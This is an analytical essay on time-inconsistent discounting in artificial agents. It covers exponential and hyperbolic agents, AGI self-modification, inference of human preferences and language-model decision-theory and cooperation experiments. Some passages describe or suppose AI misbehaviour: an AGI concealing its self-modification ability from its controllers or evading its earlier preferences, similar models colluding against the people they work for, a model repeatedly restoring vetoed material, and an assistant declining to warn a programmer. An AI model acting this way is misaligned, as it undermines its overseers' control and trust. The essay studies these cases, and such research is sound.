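The designer of an artificial agent can sometimes choose its discount curve, which nobody can do for a child. The obvious way to prevent preference reversals is to make the agent discount exponentially, but *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that there are others. It extends Strotz's condition to agents whose discounting changes as they age, as a person's might if she grew more patient.

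Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. The agent will keep its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

As in Strotz's original result, to stay consistent the agent may rescale all its remaining weights together but may not change their proportions. A designer can therefore assign any weights to calendar dates, as long as the agent uses them all its life. For example, an agent can consistently care equally about its first thousand steps and not at all about later ones, but an agent that always cares about the *next* thousand steps is inconsistent, because each step adds a reward that it previously ignored.

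Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly a moving horizon can work. An agent can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on.

| What the agent cares about | When it collects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| This step and the next, equally | never | 0 |
| The first ten steps, equally | step 10 | 10/11 |
| Every step, discounted by δ = 0.9 | step 3 | 3/4 |

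The agent with the moving horizon always plans to collect the reward at the next step, when it will be slightly larger, so it waits forever. Many game-playing programs have a moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, since most strategic games don't reward delay in this way.

If this agent foresees its own behaviour, it has two equilibria, collecting at odd steps or at even steps, like Sarver's agent without a deadline. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. But different equilibria can yield different rewards, and nothing determines which one the agent's successive selves will follow, so Lattimore and Hutter advise designers to use consistent discounting to avoid the problem.

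They also prove that an agent loses little if its discount weights change little over its whole life, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function do little harm. But their limit on the loss adds up the changes from every step, and they construct a case in which the agent loses almost as much as the limit allows. Small changes can therefore cause a large loss over many steps, as a weak bias did in O'Donoghue and Rabin's growing job.

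*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also gives its agents a fixed lifetime to keep them consistent. It calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning since the agent incorrectly anticipates her own actions". This is true of naive agents but not of sophisticated ones, which anticipate their actions correctly.

### A learner that discounts hyperbolically

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most discount exponentially, partly because it makes learning easier. The value of a situation is then the immediate reward plus a fixed fraction, γ, of the value of the next situation, so the program can use its estimate of the next situation's value to improve its estimate of the current one. With hyperbolic discounting, no single fraction works for every delay.

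Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, get around this by building a hyperbola out of exponential curves. With k = 1, the average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

A program can therefore learn what each action is worth at several values of γ and combine the results. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already proposed a similar mechanism for the brain.

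The formula also shows how an agent's preferences can reverse even though the preferences of its parts stay the same. In the 60/100 choice, exponential discounters with γ below 0.6 always prefer SS, and those with γ above 0.6 always prefer LL. The table shows how much each group contributes to the average.

| Time until SS | Lead for SS from γ below 0.6 | Lead for LL from γ above 0.6 | The average prefers |
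|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.07 | 4.35 | LL |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | 7.4 | neither |
| none | 18 | 8 | SS |

Five days ahead, the impatient discounters place almost no value on either reward, so the patient ones determine the choice. When the smaller, sooner reward (SS) is immediate, the impatient discounters value it highly enough to outweigh the patient ones.

Fedus and colleagues tested whether hyperbolic discounting helps an agent that faces a danger of unknown size. The agent chose between paths, where path i was i² steps long and ended in a reward of i. In each test run, it faced a hidden risk of dying at every step. The researchers had trained it without this risk, but with a hyperbolic discount function (k = 0.05) that matched the distribution from which they later drew the risk.

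The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' true values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single exponential rate. With γ = 0.975, an exponential agent could still pick the best path, but it undervalued long ones. For example, a reward of 10 at the end of 100 steps is worth 1.67 on average, but this agent would value it at 0.80. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on its having roughly the right beliefs about the danger. When the researchers drew the risk from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the exponential agent.

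This agent chose once and then followed its path, so it had no chance to break a plan. In a longer task, an agent that reapplied the same hyperbolic discounting at every step could turn back halfway, while one that discounted only because of the danger, like Sozou's, would have no reason to. Coping with an unknown danger therefore doesn't require time-inconsistent preferences.

The same researchers then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari video games, and its scores improved in 14 of 19 games. But another version did about equally well when it learned values at the same discount rates and chose its actions using only one of them, with exponential discounting. The improvement seems to have come from learning about several time horizons at once, and the hyperbolic preferences added nothing measurable.

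### An agent that rewrites its preferences

Designers may not always get to choose whether an agent's preferences are consistent over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could be perfectly rational and still have time-inconsistent preferences. Economists call agents rational if they can rank all their options without contradiction and choose the one they rank highest. This definition doesn't require exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937 while stressing that his assumptions were arbitrary.

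Since most ways of discounting lead to preference reversals, Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its code would "almost certainly" be inconsistent. An AGI that took its preferences from people might inherit their inconsistency. "Almost certainly" seems too strong, because although most *possible* discount functions are inconsistent, some methods of building an AI may produce consistent ones more often than not.

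A time-inconsistent AGI expects its future selves to make choices that are bad by its present preferences, so it has a reason to influence them, just as it would influence other agents. People in this position lock up their savings, but an AGI might instead be able to rewrite its own preferences.

Suppose it discounts a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it considers a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. It values them at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait, but on Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 15 and take the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy's solution is to change the discount factor to

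1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. If the AGI makes this change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, so it still values the two payments at 8 and 10, and it waits.

The new preferences meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition because each calendar date now has a permanent weight. The AGI can also still respond to events. If a 60/100 agent rewrote itself five days ahead and an emergency then made SS worth 160, it would take SS. It would do as well as an agent whose resolution is cancelled by an emergency, but it would have no resolution to be tempted to break.

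When an agent rewrites itself, the temporal self that makes the change gains lasting control over later choices. Suppose the agent faces the series of four 60/100 choices and rewrites itself when the first SS is available. It takes SS today and waits on the other three occasions. Every self likes this plan best but normally can't carry it out, because later selves want exceptions of their own. After the rewrite, they no longer do. Self-modification therefore makes the agent consistent, but it doesn't answer Strotz's question about which date's preferences deserve respect.

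Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented it from altering its goals, perhaps as a safety measure. It may dislike changing itself, or find that the change would require giving up something else it values. It may be too busy, since even a brief delay could put some of an expanding universe's resources out of reach. It may wait because revealing that it can modify itself would alarm the people who control it.

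An AGI could instead bind its future self by, for example, making it less intelligent or restricting its information, so that it would trust the old plan more than its own judgement. That would be risky if the future self faced something the plan didn't cover. The new formula also depends on how much time has passed, and time passes at different rates for objects that move very fast or come close to a black hole. An AGI that wanted to escape its earlier preferences might travel to change how much time had passed for it.

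Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to give an AI time-consistent preferences if they can, because an AI that disagrees with its future self is harder to predict. Their argument is entirely theoretical. It assumes that an AGI has an explicit utility function it can edit, which may not be true of systems that acquire their behaviour through training.

### Working out what an inconsistent person wants

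An AI with consistent preferences may still have to deal with people whose preferences are inconsistent. A program that recommends films or plans someone's day may have to infer what that person wants from their past choices. Such programs usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could stop, a program that assumes this will infer that she wants to smoke.

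*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that simulates many possible people to explain a real person's behaviour. The simulated people differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The program then calculates which of them would have been most likely to act as the real person did.

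In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she stops to eat there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to another branch closer to her starting point. The program infers that she either is behaving very randomly or is a naive planner who likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop but didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same preferences but is a sophisticated planner, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and reaches the café.

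An observer who mistook Alice for a sophisticated planner would assume she knew she would end up with a doughnut, and might conclude that she especially likes the second shop or thinks the first is closed. An observer who mistook Beth for a naive planner would see no reason for her to avoid temptation, and might conclude that she was heading for the noodle shop on the longer route and found it shut. Both are reasonable guesses, but they would lead a program to recommend the wrong restaurant.

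The four-film example shows how large the error can be. A sophisticated woman with β = 1/2 uses her only ticket in week 1 on a film worth 3 to her, although the later films are worth 5, 8 and 13. Suppose an observer knows what the first film is worth to her and tries to infer the value of the others.

| What the observer assumes | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|
| No present bias | no later film is worth more than 3 |
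| Naive, with β = 1/2 | no later film is worth more than 6 |
| Sophisticated, with β = 1/2 | the film she would otherwise have seen is worth at most 6, and others may be worth more |

Only the last conclusion is true. The observer who thinks she is naive undervalues the best film by more than half, even though that observer knows exactly how strong her bias is.

Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 50 people saw somebody choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program put the probability that this person really preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of the participants thought the person did. A program that ignored time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly divided, but they clearly didn't just count the visits. In another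 experiment, participants knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge, and they more often explained the same routes by mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences than by temptation.

Because the people on the map are imaginary, these experiments can test whether the program's judgments match those of human observers, but not whether they are right. The program also treats undiscounted values as what a person really wants. That seems sensible for the smoker who wishes she could stop, but it assumes which preferences count when a person's earlier and later ones conflict.

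### Language models and Newcomb's problem

The agents described so far have discount functions that someone specified. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and has no explicit discount function, so researchers have to infer from its answers how it makes decisions.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can work out what causal or evidential decision theory recommends, and others ask which choice the model favours. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit Oesterheld's group with discovering that more capable models tend to favour evidential theory. Anthropic found the same trend when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

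*Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, a review of Anthropic's report, suggests that the models may really be moving towards functional decision theory. The questions can't settle this, because evidential and functional theory give the same answer to almost all of them. In comments on the review, researchers who worked on the questions looked at 17 where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory. On 13 of these, the two theories give the same answer, so the model was departing from both. Only two were questions where functional theory and an updateless version of evidential theory both disagree with ordinary evidential theory. The model's departures from evidential theory are therefore poor evidence that it follows functional theory.

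Some questions also measure more than one thing. One describes an AI assistant that notices a program it is checking will learn to behave as causal theory recommends, and asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The scoring counts this as support for causal theory, but it could just as easily reflect a view about what assistants have to report. According to the review, Opus 4.7 also says it doesn't endorse evidential theory when asked directly.

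### Cooperating with a similar model

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model played ten times at each level of similarity.

| Model | What it did as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
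| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated most at 80%, in seven games out of ten, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defected |
| GPT-4o | mixed both moves at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

Without mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%.

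The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a causal reasoner would. Other models treated the score as the probability that both players would make the same move. They seldom mentioned the other player's welfare, and mostly presented cooperation as the best way to get a high score for themselves.

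A score of 60% can justify either cooperating or defecting, depending on what the agent expects the other player to do if it doesn't match the agent's move. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a player who doesn't match defects regardless of the agent's move, cooperating is better, because it is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. If a player who doesn't match makes the opposite move, cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is better because it is worth 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect.

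Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium based on this idea. They suppose that if one player switches to a new strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't change. A strategy is stable if neither player would expect to gain by switching. This definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium when b = 0 and treats the players as exact copies when b = 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome if b is above 1/2.

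The source of the score had less effect on the models' choices. It made little difference whether Kundu and colleagues said the score was based on, for example, moral dilemmas, a personality test or exam questions. When they said it came from random coin tosses or dice rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, mostly ignored it, and even these sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference.

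Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to one another. On very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that scores based on agreement led to almost constant defection. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading one another's answers and reasoning, they gave higher scores and got about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating. Both players benefited from the extra cooperation, but it depended on a belief in similarity that their answers didn't support. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar models could use such signals to collude against the people they work for.

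### Would a language model bargain with itself?

These results show that many language models can infer someone else's choice from their own. Intertemporal bargaining requires more, because the other player is the agent itself at a later time. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the models had no plan to keep and no later choice to protect.

The agent would also need a recurring temptation. To find out whether a language model has one, researchers would have to offer it the same two rewards twice, once further in advance than the other, as Read and colleagues did with people. Asking whether it would prefer $100 today or $110 next month isn't enough, because the model never receives the money and its answer may just repeat what people tend to write about such choices. Even if an agent really earned money, its choices might not reveal its impatience. As Miller and Yampolskiy point out, anyone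 who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever their other preferences.

Breaking a plan isn't proof of temptation either. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* mentions that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, kept putting back material that had already been vetoed. The model might have been giving in to something like a preference for its own version, or it might have lost track of the instruction. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the instruction just before each choice, because a reminder should fix forgetfulness but would do less to change a preference.

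People remember their lapses imperfectly but can't easily erase them. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, unless the software around it supplies a record, which may be complete, partial or edited. Bénabou and Tirole's weak-willed drinker resists drinking on Saturday only if there is at least a 60% chance that on Sunday she would remember a lapse. An agent in her position with no record would have no reputation with itself to protect, while one with a full log would always meet the 60% condition.

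A very long record could again weaken the motive to wait. Suppose an agent has a fixed tendency to wait but starts with no idea how strong it is. With no record, waiting once instead of yielding raises its estimated chance of waiting next time by 0.33. After ten recorded choices, waiting once more instead of yielding raises the estimate by only 0.08, and after a thousand, by 0.001. In the series of thirty 60/100 choices, the agent needs a difference of 0.27 to make waiting worthwhile. Developers can collect thousands of choices from copies of the same model, so an agent that knew these results would learn almost nothing about itself from one more choice.

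Today's choice could still matter by *causing* later ones. A language model's output depends on the text in its context, so a lapse in its log might make another lapse more likely. But this might happen only because the model continues the pattern it sees, without predicting its own behaviour. To test for self-prediction, researchers could give two groups of agents the same log of broken resolutions and tell only one group that the log was its own. If self-prediction matters, that group should give in more often. But such a difference might not be due to self-prediction, because the coin-toss results suggest that a model may respond to a label even when the label carries no information.

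People can also inspect an artificial agent in ways they can't inspect a person. Parfit's driver had to read a stranger's face, but someone dealing with a language model could run a copy a hundred times and count how often it pays. This makes policy choice more useful to an artificial agent than to most people, because its policy can affect how others treat it before it acts. The trials are good evidence only if the copy can't tell it is being tested. They also can't show whether the operator will change the agent's instructions after the rescue, so the driver would have to predict the operator's behaviour too.
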